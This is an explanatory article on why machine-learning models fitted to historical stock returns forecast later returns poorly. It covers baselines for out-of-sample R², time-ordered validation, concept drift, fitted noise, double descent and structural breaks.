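# Why supervised models trained on past market data predict later data poorly

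## Predicting returns from past market data

Return prediction means forecasting how much an asset's price will change over a coming day, month or year, using only information available beforehand. A supervised algorithm fits a model to historical examples, each pairing what an investor could have known on some date with the return that followed. Economists began with linear regressions on a handful of variables, and many now use tree-based methods and neural networks that take hundreds of them.

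Models trained on past market data often fit that data increasingly well without getting much better at predicting new data. For example, a researcher might train a neural network on ten years of stock returns. With each epoch (one pass through the training data), the network's average error on those ten years falls, but its error on validation data, which is not used for training, dips slightly at first and then barely changes. The researcher keeps the best version and runs it on the following year, where it does worse than a rule that always predicts no change. This can happen even when the code has no bugs.

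### The prediction task

At time $t$ the model receives a list of features $x_t$, which are numbers known by that date: the stock's return over the past year, say, or the company's dividend relative to its share price, or the interest rate on Treasury bills. The target is the return over the next period, $r_{t+1}$. Many studies subtract the Treasury bill rate first, to isolate what investors earn for taking risk. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, write the relation as

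$$r_{t+1} = g^*(x_t) + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $g^*(x_t)$ is the average return to expect given the features and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part that nobody could have forecast from them. Nobody observes $g^*$. The researcher picks a family of functions $g(x;\theta)$, such as straight lines or neural networks, and the algorithm searches for the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise the average squared error over $N$ training examples:

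$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum \left(r_{t+1} - g(x_t;\theta)\right)^2.$$

With squared-error loss, the best possible forecast is the average return given the features, so the model is trained to predict that average rather than the direction of the next move. Squaring also makes an error of 10 percentage points count a hundred times as much as an error of 1 point, and stock returns include many extreme values.

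Gu and colleagues apply the same function $g^*$ to all stocks and all months, which lets the model learn from the whole sample at once. This assumes that the relation between features and returns does not change over time.

### Why returns and not prices

A model that forecasts tomorrow's price instead of its return will usually look very accurate on a chart, because daily price changes are small relative to the chart's range. Suppose a stock index stands at 5,000 and typically moves by 1% a day, or 50 points. A rule that repeats today's price as tomorrow's forecast misses by about 50 points, which is hard to see on a chart whose axis may span several thousand. *High-performance stock index trading* (2019) reports an average error of 0.64% for this rule on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over one test period. The rule is useless for trading because it never gives a reason to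 buy or sell.

Correlation is also a poor check. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, point out that the correlation between forecast and actual index levels often exceeds 0.99 for any model that stays close to the last price. A chart of forecast and actual prices misleads too, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) explain in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*. A forecast that copies the last price is the true series shifted one step to the right. Readers notice how close the two lines are horizontally, but the forecast error is the vertical gap. Zooming in on a few days makes the shift visible, as *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates with forecasts of a single stock.

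Restating the problem in returns removes the illusion. If $P_t$ is the price at time $t$, the return is

$$r_{t+1} = \frac{P_{t+1} - P_t}{P_t},$$

and a model that sets its price forecast equal to $P_t$ has forecast a return of exactly zero. What looked like skill on the price chart is the zero forecast, the baseline that a useful model has to beat. It can be a hard one. In a random walk, where each price equals the previous price plus an unpredictable step with an average of zero, no method can improve on copying the last value except by luck, and Hewamalage and colleagues count stock market data among the series that come close to this.

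Prices also drift out of the range the model was trained on. A model fitted while an index moved between 1,000 and 4,500 has no examples at 6,000, and many machine-learning methods cannot extrapolate that far. Returns, by contrast, stay on roughly the same scale whatever the level of the index.

### Out-of-sample R² and its baselines

The usual score for a return forecast is the out-of-sample R², the share by which the model's squared error on unseen data falls below a baseline's:

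$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum (r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1})^2}{\sum (r_{t+1} - b_{t+1})^2}.$$

Here $\hat r_{t+1}$ is the model's forecast, $b_{t+1}$ is the baseline's forecast, and the sums run over the test data only. A score of 1% means the model's squared error is 1% smaller than the baseline's. A negative score means the model's squared error is larger than the baseline's, and the score has no lower bound.

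Two baselines are the most common. Gu and colleagues set $b$ to zero for individual stocks. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, forecast the US market as a whole and set $b$ to the historical mean, the average of all returns up to the period before the forecast. A rough calculation shows why each baseline suits its problem.

Suppose a stock earns 1% a month on average, its monthly returns have a standard deviation of 15%, and five years of history are available. The average of those 60 monthly returns has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, which is larger than the true average it estimates. Using this historical average as the forecast makes the squared error about 1.7% higher than using the true average would. Predicting zero makes it only 0.4% higher. The zero forecast would therefore have an out-of-sample R² of about 1.2% relative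 to the historical average, even though it uses no information about the stock.

For the market index, however, the historical mean is a better forecast than zero. With an average monthly return of 0.6%, a standard deviation of 4.5% and eighty years of data, the historical mean is fairly precise and adds about 0.1% to the squared error, while predicting zero adds about 1.8%. A model that learned only that stocks tend to rise would therefore reduce squared error by about 1.6% relative to predicting zero.

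Only a small part of any return is predictable, so the choice of benchmark can change a model's score by as much as the effects researchers look for. When Gu and colleagues rescored their stock forecasts against historical means, the monthly R² of every method rose by roughly three percentage points, although the forecasts had not changed.

The historical mean can also be calculated in several ways. Campbell and Thompson average returns back to 1871, whereas *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) averages over a recent window of fixed length. A shorter window generally gives a noisier mean, which is easier to beat, so an R² means little unless its baseline is stated. With many stocks, R² also depends on how months are weighted. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) reports one R² that pools all stocks and months, so that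 months with more listed stocks count for more, and another that averages the monthly scores.

### Splitting the data by date

Researchers divide their data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. In forecasting, these normally follow one another in time. The algorithm fits the coefficients on the training set. The researcher then uses the validation set to choose settings that the algorithm does not fit, such as the size of the network, the strength of a penalty on large coefficients, or the epoch at which to stop. Researchers use the test set only for a final score.

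In most other uses of machine learning, it is standard to shuffle the examples before dividing them. The timeline below shows both methods on ten years of data. It uses whole years for simplicity; in practice, shuffling scatters single days or months.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In time order | train | train | train | train | train | train | validate | validate | test | test |
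| Shuffled | train | test | train | train | validate | train | test | train | train | validate |

In the shuffled row, the model that forecasts 2016 has already trained on data from 2017 and 2018, which no investor had in 2016. Hewamalage and colleagues say that shuffling turns forecasting into filling in missing values. If a pattern held from 2015 to 2022 and then disappeared, a model that relied on it would pass the shuffled test on 2016 and 2021, when the pattern still held, but fail the time-ordered test on 2023 and 2024.

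A same-period holdout, which contains withheld data from the same dates as the training data, is still useful because it measures whether the model has learned something that extends to other examples from the same market conditions. A later-period holdout, with data from after the training period ends, measures whether what the model learned still holds. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) notes that shuffled validation can be the better choice for short or stationary series because it makes fuller use of the data, but market data may not be stationary.

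A single split in time order yields only one test period, which may be unusually calm or volatile. Walk-forward testing uses several. The researcher trains on data up to some date, forecasts the next period, moves the date forward and repeats, then scores all the forecasts together. With an expanding window, each round trains on all history so far, which gives the algorithm more examples from which to average out noise. With a rolling window, each round trains on a fixed length of recent history, which drops older examples that may no longer apply. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most forecasters prefer the expanding window, especially for short series.

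For their 1987 forecasts, Gu and colleagues trained their models on data from 1957–1974 and validated them on data from 1975–1986. For 1988, they trained on 1957–1975 and validated on 1976–1987, and so on each year until 2016. This procedure keeps the data in chronological order, but it leaves a gap between training and testing. The coefficients behind the 1988 forecasts come from data that end in 1975, so market changes over the next twelve years could have made them less accurate before the test began.

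Walk-forward testing is also the usual basis of a backtest, a simulation of how a trading strategy would have done on past data. When each return covers several days, researchers have to remove training examples whose return periods overlap the test period.

### Stationarity, covariate shift and concept drift

A series is stationary if its probability distribution does not depend on the date. In the strict version that Hewamalage and colleagues use, the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values stays the same when the run is shifted in time. US short-term interest rates are clearly not stationary. Campbell and Thompson note that the behaviour of these rates changed dramatically in 1951, when an agreement with the Treasury ended the Federal Reserve's practice of holding rates down to help the government borrow. Statistics from the 1940s are therefore a poor guide to rates in later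 decades.

For a prediction model it matters which part of the distribution changes. The joint distribution of features and returns at time $t$ splits into two factors:

$$p_t(x, r) = p_t(x)\, p_t(r \mid x).$$

Covariate shift is a change in $p_t(x)$, the distribution of the features, while the relation between features and returns stays the same. The dividend yield of US stocks (dividends divided by price) had rarely been below 3% before the 1990s and was under 2% by the end of that decade. Even if the relation between yields and later returns had not changed, a regression line fitted to the old range of yields had no data to support it in the new one. Campbell and Thompson quote an earlier warning by Campbell and the economist Robert Shiller that a linear forecast should not be trusted so far outside the observed range.

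Concept drift is a change in $p_t(r \mid x)$, the relation between the features and returns. Suppose stocks that fall sharply one week tend to recover the next. Funds notice and begin buying these stocks on Friday afternoon. The recovery now happens before the next week begins, so a sharp fall no longer predicts the next week's return. The feature's distribution hasn't changed, but the coefficient the model learned is now wrong.

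Papers use different terms for a change in the relation between inputs and target. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls it concept shift, while *CaDrift* (2026) calls it "real" drift and uses "virtual" drift for covariate shift. *CaDrift* also sorts changes by pace: they can be abrupt, build up in small steps, or alternate between old and new conditions before the new ones take over. Old conditions can also return, and a rolling window will then have discarded data that is useful again.

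Covariate shift is much easier to detect than concept drift. *Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) checks for it by plotting the distributions of a model's most important features in the training and test periods to see how far they overlap. This check needs no data on returns, which also means it cannot reveal concept drift. Concept drift shows up only in the returns, where noise may hide it for years.

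### Volatility clustering

The volatility of market returns visibly changes over time, but this need not affect a forecast of the returns themselves. Large moves tend to follow large moves, up or down, and small moves tend to follow small ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot described this pattern, called volatility clustering, in 1963. The size of today's return therefore helps to predict the size of tomorrow's, but its sign is almost no help in predicting tomorrow's sign.

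A simple model reproduces the pattern:

$$r_{t+1} = \sigma_t\, \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is independent noise with an average of zero and a variance of one, and $\sigma_t$ is a volatility that rises and falls slowly. If $\sigma_t$ doubles from 1% to 2% a day, the spread of returns doubles and the average squared error of the zero forecast quadruples. Yet zero was the best forecast before the change and it is the best forecast afterwards. Returns were unpredictable throughout.

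A jump in a model's loss during a financial crisis is weak evidence that the model has stopped working, because the baseline's loss jumps too. Out-of-sample R² corrects for this by comparing the two losses over the same dates, but it still gives more weight to volatile periods. A month with twice the volatility counts about four times as much in the sums of squared errors, so a few turbulent months can determine the R² for a decade. A turbulent year also doesn't prove that the market is non-stationary, since a process with fixed rules can alternate between calm and turbulent periods indefinitely.

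### Three causes of failure

A model may beat its baseline in validation but lose to it over the following years, by too much for a few bad months to explain. One possible cause is overfitting, in which the model learns chance patterns in the training sample that would not have recurred even if the market had stayed the same.

Another reason is that the market has changed. The model may have learned a real relation that has since weakened, vanished or reversed, or the features may have moved to values that were not in its training data.

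The remaining cause is contaminated validation, in which information from the evaluation period has reached the model or its designer. This can happen through an error, such as using a feature computed from data published only later. It can also happen without any error in the code, when a researcher tries two hundred models on the same validation years and keeps the best one. The forecasts then appear to get worse after validation, even though they may never have been accurate.

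A single model can have all of these problems at once, and a poor final score does not show which of them caused it. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a holdout from the same period as the training data, another from a later period, and an accurate count of the models tried.

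## Why models fit noise when returns are barely predictable

Overfitting alone can make a model do worse than the zero forecast, even if the market never changes. Fitting some chance patterns does little harm when the real patterns are strong, but the real patterns in returns are so weak that the harm can outweigh the benefit of everything the model has learned. For linear regression in an unchanging market, the harm can be calculated exactly.

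### Weak signal and short history

Traders remove most of the predictability in returns by trading on it. Suppose a fund's research implies that a $100 stock will be worth $103 in a month. The fund buys until it has pushed the price close to $103. Anyone who later trains a model on this stock's returns will find little of the 3% left. The price still moves when unexpected news arrives, but those moves are noise to the model. *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?* (Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz, 2020) illustrates the result with rough numbers for an average stock, which earns about 5% a year more than cash, with a volatility of nearly 40%.

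Some predictability survives because exploiting it may cost too much in trading fees or require too much risk. Even a small amount can be valuable. If a stock's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 15%, a true R² of 0.4% means that the predictable part has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points a month. Competition among traders makes a much larger figure unlikely. *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* (2021) also attributes the weak signal to the market mechanism itself.

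More data would help, but researchers have to wait for new monthly returns, whereas a company training a self-driving car can send the car out for another 100,000 miles. Satellite images and web traffic, often described as big data, add features but leave the number of returns unchanged, as Israel and colleagues point out.

Sampling the same history more often doesn't always help either. A month has about 21 trading days, so daily data contain about 21 times as many observations. But if a feature changes slowly, as the dividend yield does, the return it predicts for a day is only about 1/21 of the return it predicts for a month. Daily noise is smaller than monthly noise by a factor of only about √21, so R² falls by a factor of about 21, which cancels the gain. Features that predict very short-lived price movements do benefit from more frequent data, although large investors would move prices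 too much by trading on them.

Returns over longer horizons look more predictable, but there are fewer separate periods to learn from. Israel and colleagues predict US stock market returns from the ratio of share prices to a long-run average of company earnings. The in-sample R² rises from 0.5% for one-month returns to 29.6% for five-year returns, while the number of separate return periods falls from 1,115 to 19. With only 19 observations, a feature unrelated to returns would still have an in-sample R² of about 5.6% on average.

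### Bias and variance

As before, let $r = g^*(x) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat g$ be the function that the algorithm learns from one training sample. A different sample from the same market would have produced a slightly different function, so let $\bar g(x)$ be the average forecast across all such samples. The error on a new observation is then

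$$r - \hat g(x) = \varepsilon + \big(g^*(x) - \bar g(x)\big) + \big(\bar g(x) - \hat g(x)\big).$$

Squaring this and taking the average gives the bias-variance decomposition:

$$E\big[(r-\hat g)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + E\big[(g^*-\bar g)^2\big] + E\big[(\hat g-\bar g)^2\big].$$

The cross terms vanish because the new noise is independent of the training sample and because the deviation of $\hat g$ from its average has mean zero.

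The noise floor is $\sigma^2$, which no model can get below. The term with $g^*-\bar g$ is the squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging the forecasts over endless training samples. A straight line fitted to a curved relation has this kind of error. The term with $\hat g-\bar g$ is the variance, which measures how much the forecasts depend on the particular training sample. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) works out the decomposition for random features, which is the relevant case for returns because next month's features will not exactly match those of any past month.

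A forecast of zero for every return has no variance, and if returns average zero, its squared bias equals the variance of their predictable part. A trained model therefore beats it only if the model's squared bias and variance add up to less than this amount. If the true R² is 0.4%, that sum must be less than 0.4% of the total variance of returns.

### What each coefficient costs

Ordinary least squares, the standard form of linear regression, has no bias when the true relation is linear in the features, so its estimation error is all variance. With one feature, scaled to have a variance of one, the estimated coefficient typically differs from the true one by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training observations. This adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the squared error of the forecasts. With $p$ features, the increase is about $\sigma^2 p/n$.

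The exact formula takes a little more work. Let $X$ be the table of training features, with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. The estimated coefficients differ from the true ones by

$$\hat\beta - \beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon,$$

which has covariance $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$ for a given $X$. If the features have covariance $\Sigma$, the expected squared error this causes in a new forecast is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\,E[(X^\top X)^{-1}]\big)$. For normally distributed features with an average of zero, $E[(X^\top X)^{-1}] = \Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$. The two covariance matrices cancel and leave the trace of a $p \times p$ identity matrix, which is $p$:

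$$\text{estimation error} = \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1}.$$

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives essentially this proof, but Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) trace the result back to 1960 in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*. They also show that it holds approximately for many features that are not normally distributed, provided $n$ and $p$ are large.

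The true coefficients do not appear in the formula, so a useless feature adds as much estimation error as a useful one. The training error falls to $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$ because the $p$ fitted coefficients also fit part of the sample's noise. Adding features therefore lowers the training error even when it makes the forecasts worse.

### An example with 50 features

Suppose a model is trained on 50 features and 5,000 independent observations, and the true R² is 0.4%. This level of predictability is plausible. *Financial Machine Learning* (Kelly and Xiu, 2023) reports that studies have found a monthly out-of-sample R² of roughly 1% for individual stocks.

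If returns have a total variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.996. The expected training error is 0.996 × (1 − 50/5,000), or about 0.986, so the in-sample R² is about 1.4%. On new data the expected error is 0.996 × (1 + 50/4,949), or about 1.006, so the out-of-sample R² is about −0.6%. Real patterns add 0.4 percentage points to the out-of-sample R², and errors in the estimated coefficients subtract 1.0.

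The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Independent observations | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.4% | −4.8% |
| 5,000 | 1.4% | −0.6% |
| 12,500 | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 25,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that least squares beats the zero forecast only if $p/n$, the ratio of predictors to observations, is smaller than the true R². With 50 predictors and a true R² of 0.004, the model needs about 12,500 observations just to match the zero forecast, which is about fifty years of daily data.

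If the signal were strong, the same 5,000 observations would be more than enough to fit the 50 features. With a true R² of 90%, the out-of-sample R² would be 89.9%.

The −0.6% is an average. In a single test on 1,000 new observations, the measured R² typically differs from it by about 0.8 percentage points in either direction because of chance, so this model would beat the zero forecast in roughly one test out of five.

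Using fewer features would help if the researcher knew which ones to keep. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and five of them account for three quarters of the predictable variance. A regression on those five alone would have an expected out-of-sample R² of about 0.2% with the original 5,000 observations. But if the researcher chooses the five by how well they fit the training sample, the selection itself fits noise. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) analyses the case where the researcher picks features at random from a pool larger than the sample. Starting from none, each added feature raises the expected error until $p$ gets close to $n$.

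Neural networks have many more parameters than this. Kelly and Xiu put the number at roughly 30,000 for the return-prediction networks of Gu and colleagues. But counting parameters can overstate how much noise a network fits, because training may stop early or hold the parameters close to zero. Patil and colleagues instead measure a model's complexity by the gap between its training error and its error on new data from the same distribution. They express this complexity as the number of features a least-squares regression would need to produce the same gap. For example, if a network trained on 5,000 observations scores 3% in training and −1% on a same-period holdout, it fits noise about as much as a regression with 100 features.

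### A negative score can hide real predictability

In the example, the model scores −0.6% although the true R² is 0.4%. A failure to beat the zero forecast is therefore weak evidence that returns are unpredictable. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, use this to put a lower bound on the true R²:

$$R^2_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{R^2_{\text{OOS}} + \mathcal{L}}{1+\mathcal{L}}.$$

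Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the forecast variance due to fitted noise, as a share of $\sigma^2$. Calculating it requires only the features. In the example, $\mathcal{L}$ is about 1.0% and the bound is 0.4%, which is the correct answer.

For US stock market returns, Chen and colleagues measure a negative out-of-sample R² but calculate that the true R² is at least 20%. The best models reach 1–2% on monthly returns. Only someone who already knew the true relation could achieve the 20%, so traders are not overlooking a profit of that size. The calculation also assumes that the noise has constant variance, which volatility clustering contradicts. The general point that measured R² can be negative even when returns are partly predictable is more secure than the 20% figure.

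### Why 3,000 stocks are not 3,000 observations

Stocks rise and fall together, so their returns contain much of the same information. Pooling 3,000 stocks therefore yields 12,500 observations in just over four months, but they contain less information than 12,500 independent observations would.

If $N$ assets have equal volatility and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average return is as noisy as the average of

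$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent assets. Israel and colleagues report an average correlation of 71% among 100 widely studied portfolios of US stocks, grouped by company size and by the ratio of book value to market value. By this formula, the 100 portfolios are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more portfolios would barely help, since $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$. Israel and colleagues also find that three common components explain at least 80% of the portfolios' joint variation from 1927 to 2019.

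Individual stocks' returns move together less than portfolios' returns do. Kelly and Xiu note that most of the variation in a single stock's return is specific to that stock, which makes large panels of stocks more informative than the portfolio figures suggest. The gain depends on the feature. An interest rate is the same for every stock in a given month, so ten years of data contain only 120 values of it, whether the researcher studies one stock or 3,000. A feature that ranks stocks against each other can benefit much more from a large panel, because comparing stocks cancels out the movement of the whole market. Some shared movement remains, since oil companies, for example, move together when the oil price changes.

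*Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about trading strategies built from return forecasts. Pooling assets can leave the estimation error too large for ordinary confidence intervals when the assets share features, or when their features depend on each other without restriction. Overlapping returns create the same kind of problem over time, because twelve-month returns calculated every month each share eleven months with the next, so 120 of them contain far fewer than 120 independent observations.

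### Double descent

According to the formula, the prediction error added by estimating the coefficients grows without limit as the number of features approaches the number of observations. When the two are equal, the regression can fit every training return exactly, including the noise. Usually only one set of coefficients does this, and some of them may be very large.

With more features than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. A common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This method is called ridgeless regression because it is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty on large coefficients shrinks to zero. Its test error falls again as more features are added. Since test error can also fall at first, with few features, researchers call the whole pattern double descent. They had noticed the peak long before the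 pattern had this name, as *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) recounts.

The error falls because a larger model can spread the same fit over more coefficients, which makes each coefficient smaller and shrinks the forecasts on new data. The table below extends the running example, using formulas from Belkin and colleagues. There are still 5,000 observations and a total true R² of 0.4%, which is divided among however many uncorrelated features the model has.

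| Features | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| 50 | −0.6% |
| 500 | −11% |
| 2,500 | −99% |
| 4,500 | about −900% |
| 5,500 | about −1,000% |
| 10,000 | −99% |
| 50,000 | −11% |
| 500,000 | −1.0% |
| 5,000,000 | −0.1% |

Increasing the number of features from 5,500 to 500,000 would cut the squared error by about 90%, but the model would still do worse than the zero forecast. Its score stays negative but rises toward zero because its forecasts shrink toward zero. Hastie and colleagues prove that, with uncorrelated features of equal variance, ridgeless regression with $p > n$ always does worse than the zero forecast unless the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 1, which would require a true R² above 50%.

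For ridgeless regression with uncorrelated features and a true R² of 20%, the formula from Hastie and colleagues gives an expected R² of about −7% at ten features per observation, and the R² stays negative at any larger size. This contradicts Kelly and Xiu, who describe the expected R² in this example as turning positive once the model is large enough. A suitable ridge penalty can make the R² positive.

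Very large models can do better when features are correlated. Suppose thousands of features are all noisy measurements of a few underlying economic conditions, and those conditions predict returns. Each new feature then helps average out the measurement noise. Hastie and colleagues show that in such a case the error can keep falling as features are added, so that the largest model has the lowest error. Economists disagree about whether very large models help in forecasting the stock market.

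### When the assumptions fail

These formulas assume that the noise has the same variance whatever the features are, which Rosset and Tibshirani acknowledge is a substantial restriction. Market data often violate this assumption, since features based on recent returns take their most extreme values in turbulent months, when returns are also noisiest. Those months strongly influence the fitted coefficients, so the estimation error can be larger than $\sigma^2p/(n-p-1)$.

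The formulas also assume that all observations come from one unchanging distribution. Under that assumption, a return from 1976 is as informative as one from last month, and a longer history always helps. If the relation between features and returns has changed, fifty years of daily data may give a very precise estimate of a coefficient that no longer applies.

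## What happens when the market changes after training

Changes in the market after training can add to a model's loss, on top of the cost of fitted noise.

### Why the relation changes

Investors' attitude to risk varies over the business cycle. People who fear losing their jobs want a larger reward for holding shares, so the same dividend yield can predict a higher return in a recession than in a boom. Price trends also depend on the state of the economy. QuantPedia's *Boundaries of Time Series Momentum* (2026) summarises work by Matti Suominen and Erik Hjalmarsson, who find that stock market trends tend to continue in normal times but reverse when valuations or the slope of the yield curve approach their 10- or 20-year extremes. A model that uses only past returns would seem to stop working at those extremes, which can look like concept drift when the cause is a missing feature. A model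 that also included valuations could learn the reversal as part of one stable relation if its training data covered earlier extremes.

Changes in trading rules can alter price patterns overnight. In 2001, US exchanges switched from quoting share prices in fractions of a dollar, such as sixteenths, to quoting them in cents. Before then, stocks tended to rise the day after a fall partly because the closing trade was sometimes at the buyers' price one day and the sellers' price the next. Quoting in cents narrowed the gap between those two prices and shrank this effect, so a coefficient fitted to earlier data overstated the rebound.

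New technology can speed up the market's response to news. If investors take three days to absorb an earnings report, good news yesterday predicts a gain today. Once software reads the report and trades within seconds, the gain is over before a model that uses daily data can forecast it. Traders can also remove a pattern by exploiting it. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* that old data can mislead partly because predictors decline after they become widely known.

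Other changes come from single events. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and oil prices jumped, a model trained on the previous three years had no comparable shock to learn from. In the 2008 financial crisis, borrowing costs moved outside their earlier range, which is an example of covariate shift. Stocks in different industries also began to move together much more closely.

It is hard to tell when a relation changed. Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, regress US stock market returns on economic indicators and past returns, using a 15-year window that they move forward a month at a time. They then search for dates when the whole set of coefficients shifts. The clearest break is in December 1982, followed by November 1963 and January 2002. These dates are only suggestive, because neighbouring windows share 179 of their 180 months. The estimated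 coefficients therefore change gradually even if the true ones are constant, and a search for breaks can divide this gradual movement into separate regimes that don't exist. The algorithm also found many more breaks when Coqueret and Laguerre allowed shorter segments.

Only some changes in a return series harm a forecast. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) separates "temporal shift", a change in the mean, variance or autocorrelation of a single series, from a change in its relation to other series. For return forecasts, the kind of temporal shift also matters. The best forecast stays the same if only the variance changes, as in volatility clustering, but if the mean changes, a model that has learned the old mean will be off by the difference between the old and new means in every period.

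### The cost of outdated coefficients

For a linear model, the cost of a change has a simple formula. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with an average of zero and a variance of one. Returns follow $r = x^\top\beta_{\text{train}} + \varepsilon$ during training and $r = x^\top\beta_{\text{later}} + \varepsilon$ afterwards. Least squares gives $\hat\beta = \beta_{\text{train}} + u$, where $u$ is the estimation error and averages zero. The forecast error on later data is then

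$$r - x^\top\hat\beta = \varepsilon + x^\top(\beta_{\text{later}} - \beta_{\text{train}}) - x^\top u.$$

The cross terms vanish when this is squared and averaged, because $\varepsilon$ and $u$ both average zero and are independent of each other and of the new features. For any fixed vector $a$, the average of $(x^\top a)^2$ is $\|a\|^2$, the sum of its squared entries. With normally distributed features, the expected loss is therefore

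$$\sigma^2 + \|\beta_{\text{train}} - \beta_{\text{later}}\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1}.$$

The last term is the estimation error described earlier, which shrinks as the number of training observations $n$ grows. The middle term does not contain $n$, so collecting ten times as much data from before the change would not reduce it. The extra data would give a more precise estimate of $\beta_{\text{train}}$, but a different coefficient applies after the change.

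Coqueret and Laguerre prove a version of this result for large models, including those with more features ($p$) than observations ($n$). When $p$ exceeds $n$, ridgeless regression learns only a fraction $n/p$ of the old relation, so the change causes only that fraction of the error it would cause if the regression had learned the whole relation. But the regression also misses the remaining $1 - n/p$ of the new relation.

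The zero forecast has an expected loss of $\sigma^2 + \|\beta_{\text{later}}\|^2$. If every coefficient shrinks by the same factor, a model with unlimited training data beats the zero forecast only if the coefficients keep more than half their original size. The table applies this to the earlier example of 50 features with a true R² of 0.4% during training.

| Coefficients after training | Out-of-sample R², unlimited training data | Out-of-sample R², 5,000 observations |
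|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.4% | −0.6% |
| Down by a quarter | 0.2% | −0.8% |
| Halved | 0.0% | −1.0% |
| Zero | −0.4% | −1.4% |
| Reversed in sign | −1.2% | −2.2% |

Unlimited data improves every row by the same 1.0 percentage points, so it doesn't change the differences between rows, which come from the change in the market. Returns could also remain just as predictable but depend on different features. If the new coefficients are uncorrelated with the old ones, the model does as badly as if the relation between features and returns had vanished.

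A trading strategy can stay profitable after a market change that sharply lowers the model's R². Coqueret and Laguerre show that, with independent features, the expected return of a strategy that invests in proportion to the forecast is proportional to $\beta_{\text{train}}^\top\beta_{\text{later}}$. If all coefficients halve, the R² with unlimited data is zero, but the strategy still earns half as much as before, ignoring trading costs.

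### How much history to use

Some of the training data usually come from after the most recent change. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) shows that also keeping some older data often improves predictions, because older data reduce variance even though they add bias.

Suppose the coefficients changed once, by a vector $\Delta$, and the training data contain $n_{\text{old}}$ observations from before the break and $n_{\text{new}}$ from after it. Least squares then estimates roughly the average of the old and new coefficients, weighted by the number of observations. If $n = n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}$ is large compared with the number of features, the extra loss from bias and variance is approximately

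$$\left(\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n}\right)^2\|\Delta\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share of old data in the training set:

$$\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n} = \frac{\sigma^2 p}{2\,\|\Delta\|^2\, n_{\text{new}}}.$$

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, using all available history is best. The formula is consistent with Pesaran and Timmermann's result that old data are more useful when the break is small, when the signal is weak relative to the noise, and when little time has passed since the break.

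For example, suppose a single feature has a true R² of 0.4%, then its coefficient halves, and 1,000 daily observations follow. Pesaran and Timmermann's exact formula for one normally distributed feature gives the following increases in mean squared forecast error, as a share of the noise variance.

| Old observations included | Cost of outdated data | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000% | 0.100% | 0.100% |
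| 1,000 | 0.025% | 0.050% | 0.075% |
| 5,000 | 0.069% | 0.017% | 0.086% |
| 20,000 | 0.091% | 0.005% | 0.095% |

With the coefficient halved, the best choice is to use as many old observations as new ones. Even twenty thousand old observations, about eighty years of data, are slightly better than none. But if the coefficient had reversed in sign instead, the best number would be only about 30.

With 50 features, estimation error matters far more. If their coefficients halve, it is best to keep using all the old data until 25,000 new observations are available, about a century of daily returns. The resulting forecasts can still do worse than always forecasting zero. With 1,000 new observations and 5,000 old ones, using all the data adds about 0.9% to the loss and using only the new data adds 5.3%, while forecasting zero adds 0.1%.

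These calculations assume that the researcher knows when the break happened and that the features are independent of the noise at every date. The dividend yield violates the independence assumption because an unexpected fall in share prices raises the yield.

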